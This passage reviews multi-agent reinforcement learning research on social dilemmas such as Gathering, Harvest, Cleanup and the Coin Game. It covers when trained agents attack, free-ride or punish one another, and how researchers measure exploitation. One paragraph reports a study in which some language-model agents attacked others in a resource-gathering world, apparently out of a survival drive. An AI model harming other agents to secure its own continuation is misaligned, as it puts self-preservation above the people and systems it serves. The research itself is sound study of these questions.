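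Several outlets linked aggression to intelligence. Quartz wrote that more intelligent networks became aggressive more quickly when aggression benefited them, and asked how the two might be linked. It also reported that more capable agents cooperated more in Wolfpack, which is the main evidence against any general link. IFLScience later gave a more careful account, describing the study as being about how cooperation evolves, but it still said that each player's task was to gather more apples than the other. In such a contest, an agent would gain from hurting its rival even if it collected no extra apples itself, an incentive that Gathering does not contain.

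Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, criticised the excitement, arguing that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment because an AI system that plays a game with a laser will naturally fire it when this helps it win. He advised against giving AI systems guns. He was right that the firing itself is unsurprising, but the agents had the laser beam in every version of Gathering and used it much more in some than in others. The experiment provides evidence about which conditions make an available weapon worth using and how the difficulty of aiming affects whether agents learn to use it.

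Leibo and colleagues set out to answer that kind of question. They call their approach descriptive because they wanted to know what social effects emerge when agents follow a particular learning rule, not how agents ought to behave. In DeepMind's summary, they compare the agents to the rational, self-interested individuals of economic models and hope that such simulations will help people test policies for traffic, the economy and the environment. A grid world with two players is much simpler than any of these systems, and the study doesn't show that its results apply to them.

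### Other games in which attacking is optional

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform for grid-world games with up to a million agents. The paper reports that trained agents in its gathering game first rush to the food but try to kill each other when two of them come close. This resembles the behaviour in Gathering under scarcity, but the short description gives no attack rates and does not compare scarce with plentiful food.

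Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, varied the number of agents in a survival game adapted from MAgent, with 160 pieces of food on the map. With 230 agents, 227 survived on average, and the agents learned to gather food instead of killing each other. With 630 agents, only 490 survived. Those near the food rushed toward it, while those further away started killing other agents.

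The result fits the idea that scarcity encourages attacks, but the rewards also encouraged group attacks directly. An agent gained 5 points for eating and 1 for joining a group attack, and lost 0.1 for attacking alone. An agent too far from the food to reach it in time could therefore gain points by joining a group attack, even if no rival's death left it more to eat. The larger population also crowded the map, giving agents more targets and more partners for group attacks.

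Other designers reward attacks more openly. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a MAgent game called jungle in which agents get more reward by attacking one another than by eating. Attacks in this game show little beyond the agents' ability to learn what the designer rewards.

Putting a rival out of action for a while does not always make fighting worthwhile. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation in which tribes of artificial creatures carry bricks and can fight. At one stage, the winner of a fight got no reward of its own, but the loser dropped its brick and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. To get enough fighting for some creatures to specialise in attack or defence, the designer then added a direct reward for winning, which worked.

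Neural MMO, a platform modelled on online role-playing games, places many agents on a large map where they need food and water to stay alive. In the version that *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes, the only reward is 1 point for each step an agent survives. Attacks still bring an immediate benefit, because each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A close-range attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill an agent at full health, and gives the attacker enough food for ten steps, the same amount as two forest tiles provide.

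In Neural MMO, an agent can move and attack in the same step, and in the main combat experiments the game chose the target automatically. Attacking therefore required little skill and took no time away from foraging, whereas in Gathering it requires skill and takes time. The main risk was that the other agent might strike first. Populations trained with combat easily beat populations trained only to forage in a tournament that allowed fighting. But agents learned to keep their distance, and larger populations spread out over more of the map. Agents can move away instead of fighting if there is food elsewhere.

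Later figures show what a whole population of fighters does to itself. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, tested trained policies in worlds filled with copies of the same policy. The default reward was now −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, so agents still had nothing to gain except survival. On small maps, these policies produced the following averages:

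| Trained policy | Lifetime in steps | Other agents killed |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 132 | 0 |
| Combat | 52 | 1 |

If each agent kills one other on average, nearly every death must be a killing. Agents trained to avoid death therefore died much sooner once they had learned to fight. Yet in tournaments where different policies shared a world, the trained combat policy had a skill rating of 1,150, compared with 900 for a hand-written foraging policy. Peaceful groups lived longer, but fighters did better in mixed groups, as one would expect in a social dilemma. The evidence is incomplete because the ratings compare a trained policy with a hand-written one, and Suarez and colleagues did not measure the payoffs for each pairing of trained policies.

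Neural MMO has since added a market where agents can buy and sell items. In the competition described in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 128 agents shared each map and the organisers judged entrants by how many tasks their agents completed. Under that rule, how much an attack helps an agent depends on its task as well as on what it can take.

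Attacks can also appear without training on a reward. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that some language models attacked other agents in a resource-gathering world, while other models did not. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) replaced learning with evolution, with populations above 60,000 in the largest worlds. Its agents gather resources and, when they reproduce, pass on slightly altered copies of their small neural networks. An agent that dies drops whatever it was carrying, so its killer can eat what it had collected.

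Agents that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind agents but more accurately, making about 75 kills per 100 attacks. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialised predation. They caution that blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they had gathered in dense clusters where almost any attack would hit.

They also varied the strength of the attack, with four runs at each setting. The other rules stayed the same, so agents could still attack whenever they chose. At full strength, one attack killed every agent in the 3 × 3 area in front of the attacker. When they halved the damage, so that killing a healthy agent took two attacks, agents attacked much less often and fewer of their attacks killed. The population grew, and agents spent more of their time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had only a small further effect. Natural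 selection favoured attacking less when a kill took more effort, which matches the break-even calculation, where a larger k makes an attack less profitable.

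## How do researchers identify an exploitative policy?

To show that a policy raises an agent's return by lowering a co-player's, researchers need to know both players' returns and what those returns would have been if the agent had behaved differently. Few studies establish all of this. Most begin by counting an action that may indicate exploitation, which is easy to do but also easy to misinterpret. Playing policies against one another gives better evidence, and changing one agent at a time gives better evidence still.

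### Counting revealing actions

The rate of beam use in Gathering is one such count. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose a measure for each game in *SocialJax*, their suite of social dilemmas, because returns alone do not fully capture how agents behave. The table compares agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on a reward shared by the group.

| Game | Measure | Own reward | Shared reward |
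|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (the Coin Game) | Coins collected in the agent's own colour | 101 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 24 |
| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined, which takes several agents | 298 | 522 |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten, which reward only the other agents | 4 | 20 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received as gifts | 0.03 | 28 |
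| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 59 | 74 |

Every measure is higher with a shared reward, but some are poor indicators of exploitation. In Coins, a greedy agent also picks up coins of its own colour, so the count of own-colour coins falls only from 164 with a shared reward to 101 with selfish agents. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the pair's combined return by one point. Since selfish agents had an average return of 39, they must have taken roughly 60 such coins, while agents with a shared reward took almost none. A count of wrong-coloured coins would have separated the groups much more clearly.

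Guo and colleagues point out a different flaw in the Harvest measure, which stays high even if agents pick no apples. Agents with an added incentive to favour their co-players left more apples on the open map than agents with a shared reward (38 compared with 24), but their return was lower (255 compared with 420).

In Coop Mining, ranking groups by how much gold they mine can put them in the wrong order. Agents that exchanged part of their reward with co-players mined less gold than selfish agents (204 pieces versus 298) but earned a higher return (741 versus 446).

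Researchers can let agents learn which actions harm them, rather than choosing a telltale action in advance. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a random choice would, which is 12.5% when there are eight possible actions. But the label depends on which agent's reward is used. An agent that strips an orchard loses reward when a neighbour fines it, so its network could learn to label the fine a defection.

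Lerer and Peysakhovich judge a co-player's action by how much the co-player gains from it. Their retaliating agent stores a cooperative policy for each player from training. When the co-player departs from its cooperative policy, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half start with the action the co-player took and half with the action its cooperative policy would have chosen, and both players cooperate from then on. The co-player's gain is the difference in its average reward between the two sets of simulations. A harmless detour on the way to a coin therefore counts as a gain of roughly zero.

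How an agent detects defection makes a large difference to its score. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent that treated every departure from the cooperative policy as defection and then stayed greedy for the rest of the game. Two of these agents averaged 2 points each in the Coin Game, no better than two agents that were greedy from the start. Two agents that retaliated according to the co-player's gain averaged 63 points each.

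### Building a payoff matrix from trained policies

A count describes what an agent does, but not whether doing it pays. To find out, Leibo and colleagues estimated an empirical payoff matrix, a small payoff table for trained policies, in four steps:

1. Train agents under different conditions. In Gathering, these ranged from plentiful apples and short absences to scarce apples and long absences.
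2. Sort the policies into cooperators and defectors. Instead of applying the two thresholds in their formal definition, Leibo and colleagues used policies from the plentiful conditions as cooperators and policies from the scarce conditions as defectors.
3. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other in the full game, covering all four pairings.
4. Average the returns over many episodes until they settle, then check whether the four averages satisfy the inequalities for a social dilemma.

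Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores for the Coin Game illustrate the last step: R = 68, P = 2, T = 109 and S = −56. R is larger than both P and S, and 2R (136) is larger than T + S (53). Greed is 109 − 68 = 41 and fear is 2 − (−56) = 58. Both are positive, so the payoffs from the trained policies form a prisoner's dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the procedure for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of the rest produced a prisoner's dilemma. The reason for fear in these games is less obvious than the reason for greed. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so it earns less than it would by fighting back.

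In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from settings with a large group bonus and capture radius. The same procedure produced all three classic games there: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The motive for a lone capture therefore differs between versions of Wolfpack.

The matrix can mislead when policies play outside the conditions they trained in. The peaceful agents in Gathering trained where apples were plentiful and had little need to dodge a beam. If such an agent does badly against an aggressive one when apples are scarce, part of its loss may come from inexperience rather than restraint. An agent that had learned to dodge but never to attack might earn more, which would lower the estimated fear.

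### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A full payoff table for twelve players who each choose between two policies has 4,096 cells. But if the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so a Schelling diagram can show the whole game as two curves.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the definition that researchers now commonly use. Let R_c(ℓ) be the average return of cooperators, and R_d(ℓ) that of defectors, when ℓ of the N players cooperate. An agent with ℓ cooperating co-players gets R_c(ℓ + 1) if it cooperates too and R_d(ℓ) if it defects. The diagram plots both values against ℓ, and the game is a social dilemma under these conditions:

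- R_c(N) > R_d(0): everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
- R_c(N) > R_c(1): cooperating with everyone pays more than cooperating alone. (Hughes and colleagues write R_c(0), but with no cooperators there is no return to average.)
- Fear, greed or both are present: R_d(ℓ) > R_c(ℓ + 1) when ℓ is small (fear) or large (greed).

Suppose five players share a polluted river, and apples grow only if at least three of them clean it. The returns below are invented for illustration.

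| Co-players who clean | Agent's return if it cleans | Agent's return if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 |

This game involves greed, because an agent with three or four cleaning co-players earns 4 more by not cleaning. It doesn't involve fear, because an agent with fewer than two cleaning co-players gets nothing either way. If exactly three players clean, nobody gains by switching, because a cleaner who stopped would fall from 6 to 0 and a free-rider who started would fall from 12 to 8. The two free-riders can therefore keep earning twice as much as the cleaners. The group earns a total of 42, versus 50 if all five cleaned. Guo and colleagues also found greed in Clean Up, where apples also needed at least three cleaners.

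To draw such a diagram from a real game, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues obtained them by changing the environment. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In Harvest, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples where few remained. Guo and colleagues instead trained cooperators with a shared reward and defectors with individual rewards.

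The choice of policies can change which incentives a game appears to have. In Guo and colleagues' diagram for Coins, an agent with a restrained co-player does best by being restrained as well, so there is fear but no greed. Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores show strong greed in nominally the same game, where the greedy agent scores 109 points and a restrained one scores 68. The two versions have different layouts, which may explain some of the disagreement. But Guo and colleagues' diagram would also show no greed if the selfishly trained agents were slower at reaching coins, since defecting could then score poorly even where a more skilful agent would gain from it.

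Perolat and colleagues used the diagrams to track how incentives changed during training in their twelve-agent orchard. After 500 episodes, whenever an agent switched from tagging to not tagging, every other agent's return fell. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did, although the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers. Once more than five agents were not tagging, each additional non-tagger raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. By then the taggers were benefiting from other agents' restraint, which researchers could not have learned by counting beam shots.

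### Measures for the whole group

Perolat and colleagues also introduced four measures of how a group fares, because individual returns can fall even while agents become more skilled. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is agent i's return, the measures are as follows, each averaged over episodes:

- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).
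- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect rewards: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − X) / T, where X is the total number of steps that agents spend out of the game after being tagged.

Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick apples steadily through a 1,000-step episode, but about 100 if they pick steadily and strip the orchard within the first 200 steps. In a 1,000-step episode with twelve agents, 40 hits that each remove an agent for 25 steps reduce peace from 12 to 11.

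Efficiency doesn't measure how a group divides its rewards. Suppose two groups of four agents each collect a total of 100 apples in 1,000 steps, so both groups have an efficiency of 0.1. In the first group, every agent gets 25 apples, and equality is 1. In the second, one agent gets 70 apples and the other three get 10 each. The top agent has 60 more apples than each of the others, and the formula counts each of these three differences twice, for a sum of 360. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 100 gives 0.45, and subtracting this from 1 gives an equality of 0.55.

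The agent with 70 apples may have driven the others away, or it may be the only one that learned to harvest well. Equality can't distinguish these cases. Equality can also be perfect when every agent behaves badly, as with the two greedy agents in the Coin Game that averaged 2 points each. When some returns are negative, the formula can give values outside its intended range of 0 to 1. For the greedy and restrained agents with 109 and −56 points, it gives about −0.56.

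A drop in the peace metric means that agents are tagging one another more, but not necessarily that the group is worse off. Late in Perolat and colleagues' training runs, peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose, because agents that had been tagged out could not overharvest the apples.

### Replacing one agent at a time

None of the group measures shows which agent caused an outcome. Researchers can test whether a particular agent did by replacing it, keeping everything else the same and comparing the returns.

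In the Coin Game, a greedy agent paired with a restrained co-player averages 109 points, while the co-player averages −56. When a restrained agent replaces the greedy one, both players average 68. Greed therefore raises the agent's return by 41 points and lowers its co-player's by 124. If the agent were merely clumsy and got in its co-player's way, replacing it with a competent one would instead raise both returns.

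Lerer and Peysakhovich turned such comparisons into scores for a policy X. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average return of a player using X against a co-player using Y, and S₂(X, Y) the co-player's return. C stands for the cooperative policy and D for the defecting one. Then

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D) and IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D).

Safety compares X with a defector when both face a defector, and a large negative value means that defectors can exploit X. IncentC gives what a co-player gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting. The results for the Coin Game were:

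| Policy | Return beside a copy of itself | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrained | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always greedy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Retaliates according to the co-player's gain | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Turns greedy after any departure | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The greedy policy would rank best on safety alone because no defector can exploit it, but it earns almost nothing when paired with a copy of itself. Only the policy that retaliates according to gain made cooperation worthwhile for its co-player.

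These scores depend on which defector the test uses, and a policy that withstands one defector may fail against another. A stricter test is to train a new, selfish agent alongside the fixed policy, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in the Coin Game, because the new agent can look for any way to exploit the policy. Its return approximates that of a best response. In zero-sum games, the corresponding measure is exploitability, which compares a best response with perfect play.

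If a new agent trained beside the frozen policy finds a profitable way to cheat, the policy has a weakness. If it finds none, the policy may be safe, or the new agent may not have learned well enough. For instance, new agents learned slowly beside a greedy policy because it was skilled and reached the coins first. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the test in their modified version of Pong, where the learning algorithm was unstable.

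*Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) estimates Shapley values in Harvest by replacing agents with ones that do nothing. An agent's Shapley value is its contribution to the group's total reward, averaged over the different sets of co-players it could join. One of the six agents had a value of about zero, and deactivating it barely changed the other agents' values.

A value of zero doesn't show whether an agent is idle or parasitic. An agent that only takes apples its co-players would have picked anyway adds nothing to the total, just like an agent that stands still. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at individual returns after the replacement. If the agent was taking apples from its co-players, their returns rise once it is replaced.

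### Looking inside the policy

Replacing an agent shows how its policy affects others, but not what information the policy uses. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) trains policies that make this information visible. The network first estimates concepts that people can understand, such as a co-player's position or the location of the nearest pollution, and then chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training rewards the agent for its return and penalises inaccurate estimates.

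Grupen then overwrote one estimate at a time and measured how returns changed. In a cooperative cooking game, reward collapsed for pairs that had learned to divide the work when Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about its partner, but the same change did not harm pairs that worked independently on opposite sides of the kitchen. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself exposed lazy agents, because the team's reward hardly changed when such an agent's estimate of its own position was overwritten.

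The method also uncovered free-riding in Clean Up. Agent 4 kept leaving the apple field to clean the river, and Agent 1 moved into the area Agent 4 had left and ate the apples that grew there. Changing the agents' estimates affected the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, which at first suggested that they were coordinating. Grupen then looked for pairs of changes with similar effects and found that neither agent depended on its estimates of the other. Agent 1 depended instead on its estimates of the nearest pollution and of the direction Agent 4 was facing. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2, which explains why their rewards had changed together.

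This is unusually detailed evidence that one agent relied on another's work. But dependence alone doesn't establish exploitation, since the cooks in the kitchen also depended on each other. To show that Agent 1 lowered Agent 4's return, researchers would still have to replace Agent 1 and check whether Agent 4's return rose. The method also requires agents built and trained with labelled concepts, so researchers can't apply it directly to an ordinary policy.

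Researchers can also study attacks by changing an agent's internal estimates and observing how it acts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in a simulated two-against-two game where agents can tag opponents. Overwriting an agent's estimate of whether an opponent was in range changed how likely the agent was to tag. This shows what triggers a tag, but not what the agent gains from it. The paper cautions that concepts such as this estimate do not make a policy's decisions fully transparent.

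### Aggression, defence, punishment or incompetence

The main objection to all this evidence is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. An agent may fire a beam to rob a rival, to protect itself or to punish over-harvesting, and its co-players may earn little because they are bad at the game. These explanations predict different experimental results:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
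|---|---|---|
| Defence | Retrain the agent beside co-players that have no beam | The agent stops firing |
| Punishment | Compare its targets, then replace it with an agent that never fires | It fires mainly at over-harvesters, and the group harvests less without it |
| Incompetent co-players | Replace the co-players with skilled ones | The gap in returns closes |
| Exploitation | Replace the agent with a restrained one | The newcomer earns less and the co-players earn more |

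Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment that rules out defence as the reason for firing the beam. They let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, so the others could not shoot it. That agent still learned to fire, driving the others out of one part of the map and harvesting sustainably there. It also collected more apples per episode than the agents without a beam.

Hughes and colleagues give the clearest example of punishment. In their version of Harvest, an agent could give up 1 point to fine a co-player 50 points with a beam. As a simple model of envy, they gave some agents an additional penalty whenever others were ahead of them. These agents fined co-players that over-harvested. One envious agent in a group of five made the harvest sustainable, and the group collected more apples than five ordinary agents did. Researchers who only counted beam hits would classify the envious agent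 as an aggressor.

The envious agent's punishment stopped working when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty so that it no longer coincided with the over-harvesting. The group also lost much of its reward to the fines. Group return alone would therefore have understated how well the agent protected the orchard.

Hughes and colleagues also built a game in which harming another player brings no material gain. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and the one with fewer apples can press a button that removes the other's uncollected apples. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did not learn to press the button, but envious agents did. Their behaviour was harmful but not exploitative, since it won them no extra apples.

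Incompetence is harder to rule out when agents come from different developers and differ in many ways. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate it statistically from weaknesses in particular social abilities, using a contest where 23 teams' agents played alongside unfamiliar ones. For each entry, they estimated a general success rate for scenarios with no special social demands, and seven separate abilities, including reciprocity and forgiveness. The model assigns a low ability to reciprocate to an entry that does well in general but badly where reciprocity matters, and a low general rate to one that does badly everywhere.

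The highest-scoring entries had higher general success rates, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions, so an entry's score was not good evidence of whether it was cooperative or selfish. However, the estimates depend on yes-or-no labels for what each of the 51 scenarios requires, and some labels, such as teaching and sanctioning, applied to exactly the same scenarios. The model therefore could not separate an agent's ability to punish from its ability to teach.

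## What happens when many agents share a resource that can run out?

In the commons game, introduced by Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents pick apples that regrow only near other apples. An agent can ruin the harvest just by picking too many apples. Attacking other agents can improve the harvest, because fewer agents are left to pick. Later games in the same family replace attacks with free-riding, theft or punishment.

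### How a patch of apples collapses

An empty place in the commons game grows a new apple with a probability that depends on the apples left within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10% with five or more apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. To see what this rule implies, imagine a patch of twelve places that all count as neighbours:

| Apples left in the patch | Chance that an empty place regrows | Average new apples per step |
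|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

The patch grows fastest with five apples left, but taking one more nearly halves its growth. Suppose four agents each pick an apple every five steps, or 0.8 per step in total, which is faster than the patch can ever grow. If growth always matched its average, the patch would be bare after about 35 steps, and the agents would have collected 28 apples. If one of the four were always absent, the other three would take 0.6 per step, the patch would settle at six apples, and they would collect 600 over a 1,000-step episode.

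An agent that has an orchard to itself bears the whole loss if it strips the trees. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably and took close to the best possible route. The outcome was very different with twelve agents on a larger map.

### Plenty, collapse and conflict

For about the first 900 episodes, a phase that Perolat and colleagues call naivety, agents picked whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, so firing the beam gained the agents nothing and they soon stopped using it. The group collected almost as much as it ever would.

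In the second phase, called "tragedy", the agents became so good at picking apples that the orchard was bare about halfway through the episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they were acting at random.

The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500, in a phase called maturity. Agents first learned to tag one another when apples were very scarce, then gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. As tagging spread, the orchard lasted longer, and the group's harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

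The fighting helped because it kept some agents out of the orchard. A hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, so if each of the twelve agents were hit after an average of 50 steps in play, each would be absent a third of the time, leaving an average of eight to pick apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and even by the end of training, sustainability was considerably lower than with the beam.

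Recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, the method used in 2017. Agents trained with PPO stayed in the depleted phase however long they trained and whatever settings the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that this is because PPO learns only from recent play, which contains no examples of a healthy orchard once every agent is greedy, whereas a deep Q-network also learns from stored experience. They did not test this explanation by giving PPO stored experience.

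Changing the reward got PPO agents out of the depleted phase. The method scores whole episodes by a group measure, such as the total harvest, and trains a network to predict rewards that add up to more in the better episodes. Each agent then learns from the predicted rewards instead of from the apples it picks. In one version, the network came to assign less reward to picking an isolated apple than to picking one with four neighbours, although nobody had programmed that distinction. Another version showed no significant difference between the two cases, but its agents also escaped depletion.

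### Territories and unequal shares

An agent can protect part of an orchard by keeping everyone else out, which is less crude than reducing the number of pickers. It then has the same incentive to preserve the apples as an agent that is alone. When Perolat and colleagues gave a weapon to only one of the twelve agents, that agent held a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. It collected more apples than they did, partly because it had a weapon and partly because its territory still had apples late in the episode.

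This fits the economic argument for private ownership, that owners preserve a resource because they alone get its future yield. Perolat and colleagues point to similar territories in real fisheries and in laboratory games with human players. But the agent's success came at least partly from excluding others. The experiment doesn't show how much the eleven lost, and they might well have stripped that area too.

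In another experiment all twelve agents could fire, and Perolat and colleagues varied how easy it was to defend a territory. They built four maps, three of which had the same arrangement of apples:

| Map | Did the most successful early agent keep an advantage? |
|---|---|
| Four walled regions, one entrance each | For a time, until others caught up |
| The same, but with apples closer together in one region | Yes, others never caught up |
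| Four walled regions, three entrances each | No |
| No interior walls | No |

Rewards were more unequal on maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. The agent that first learned to hold a region could take most of the reward for a long time, even though every agent had the same abilities and learning algorithm. When one region was also richer than the rest, that early lead became permanent.

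### Free-riding in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues replaced the beam that removes a rival with their fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from its target. The target stays in the game and can keep eating, so the hit leaves no extra apples for the agent that fired. A selfish agent can gain from firing only if the fine changes what its target does later, and that benefit is hard to learn. In the two-player experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents fired often at the start of training, when they acted at random, but soon learned not to.

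The Harvest game keeps the commons game's orchard but makes the apples regrow more slowly. In Cleanup, five agents share an orchard and a river some distance away. Waste builds up until it covers 40% of the river, and the dirtier the river is, the more slowly apples grow. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Free-riders don't need to attack the cleaners and would lose apples by driving them away.

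But an agent that only eats is not necessarily exploiting the one that cleans. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. Selfish pairs ended up with one cleaner and one free-rider in all ten training runs. So did pairs in which both agents received the average of the two rewards. In those pairs, the cleaner received half the reward for every apple its partner ate, so the two agents were dividing the labour.

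### Envy, guilt and concern for others

Hughes and colleagues tried to make cooperation pay by giving agents an aversion to unequal rewards, a model that economists use to explain human behaviour in similar games. An agent's reward at each step becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is what the agent earns in the game and eᵢ is a running total of its recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The sums run over its N − 1 co-players. The α term is the envy penalty, for being behind, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead, a simple model of guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

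Suppose a free-rider's running total is 10 and its four co-players each have 2. With those weights, a guilty free-rider loses 0.4 points per step for being ahead, and an envious co-player loses 10 points per step for being behind. If the envious co-player fires once, it loses 1 point but cuts the free-rider's total by 50, which removes the penalty immediately. Firing is therefore worthwhile to an envious agent even if the free-rider never changes its behaviour.

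Guilt worked best in Cleanup. Groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two cleaned large amounts of waste, and these groups harvested much more than groups of selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this lets the others eat more. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, as the benefit of envy had in Harvest. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where agents cooperate by leaving apples alone and the penalty changes with every small change in the arrangement of the apples.

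Envy had the opposite pattern, protecting the orchard in Harvest but not improving cooperation in Cleanup. A fine can discourage an agent from picking an apple, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

Guilty agents are also easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues take as evidence that these agents need most of the group to feel guilty too. A selfish agent in such a group isn't penalised for being ahead, so it can eat while the others clean. Guilt gives the cleaners no reason to fine it, because they are behind. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, pairs of agents that combine altruism with fairness both cleaned in nine of ten runs of a harder version of Cleanup, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. But these agents have a similar weakness, as the paper lists as a limitation that they tend not to punish free-riders.

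Concern for others can produce an unequal outcome even when every agent has it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five in Cleanup with several such preferences. The most productive agents were purely benevolent, meaning that each gained when its co-players' average reward rose. Together they collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing throughout training. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A benevolent cleaner has little reason to stop, because it gains when other agents eat apples.

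Most of these methods let agents see one another's rewards, which would rarely be possible outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then estimate its co-players' rewards by applying the same predictor to their observations and actions. An inequity-averse version also estimated what each co-player was likely to earn in future. Each of these five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group's total was only about 12% below that of the benevolent agents.

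The estimate of future reward matters because an agent that has just cleaned has little reward so far, even though apples are about to grow for it. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards but did not estimate future ones stopped eating altogether when the penalty for earning more than others was strong. But when agents that used the estimate could see only part of the map, they misjudged how well their co-players were doing, and cooperation collapsed.

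In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards did far worse than selfish ones, finishing with a combined return of −1,935. They either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit lowers the group's return by 51 points, so about 38 hits per episode would be enough to produce that total. In the 2018 study, by contrast, envious agents protected the orchard. The studies used different learning algorithms and group sizes, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. But the reward formula clearly creates a danger of retaliation, because a hit leaves its target 50 points worse off, which gives the target a strong reason to fire back if it is also envious.

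### Trade, theft and payment to be left alone

Agents that each hold something another wants can trade instead of fighting over it. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built Fruit Market for *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In this game, apple farmers harvest apples easily but get more reward from bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. Agents broadcast offers to those nearby, and the game carries out an exchange when two offers match, so neither agent can take the other's fruit and keep its own.

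Agents learned to specialise and trade, but only with the help of a hunger penalty. In the standard game, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, agents made almost no exchanges. They mostly harvested the fruit they preferred to eat instead of the fruit they could harvest efficiently, and they ate it as soon as they had it, so they had nothing to trade.

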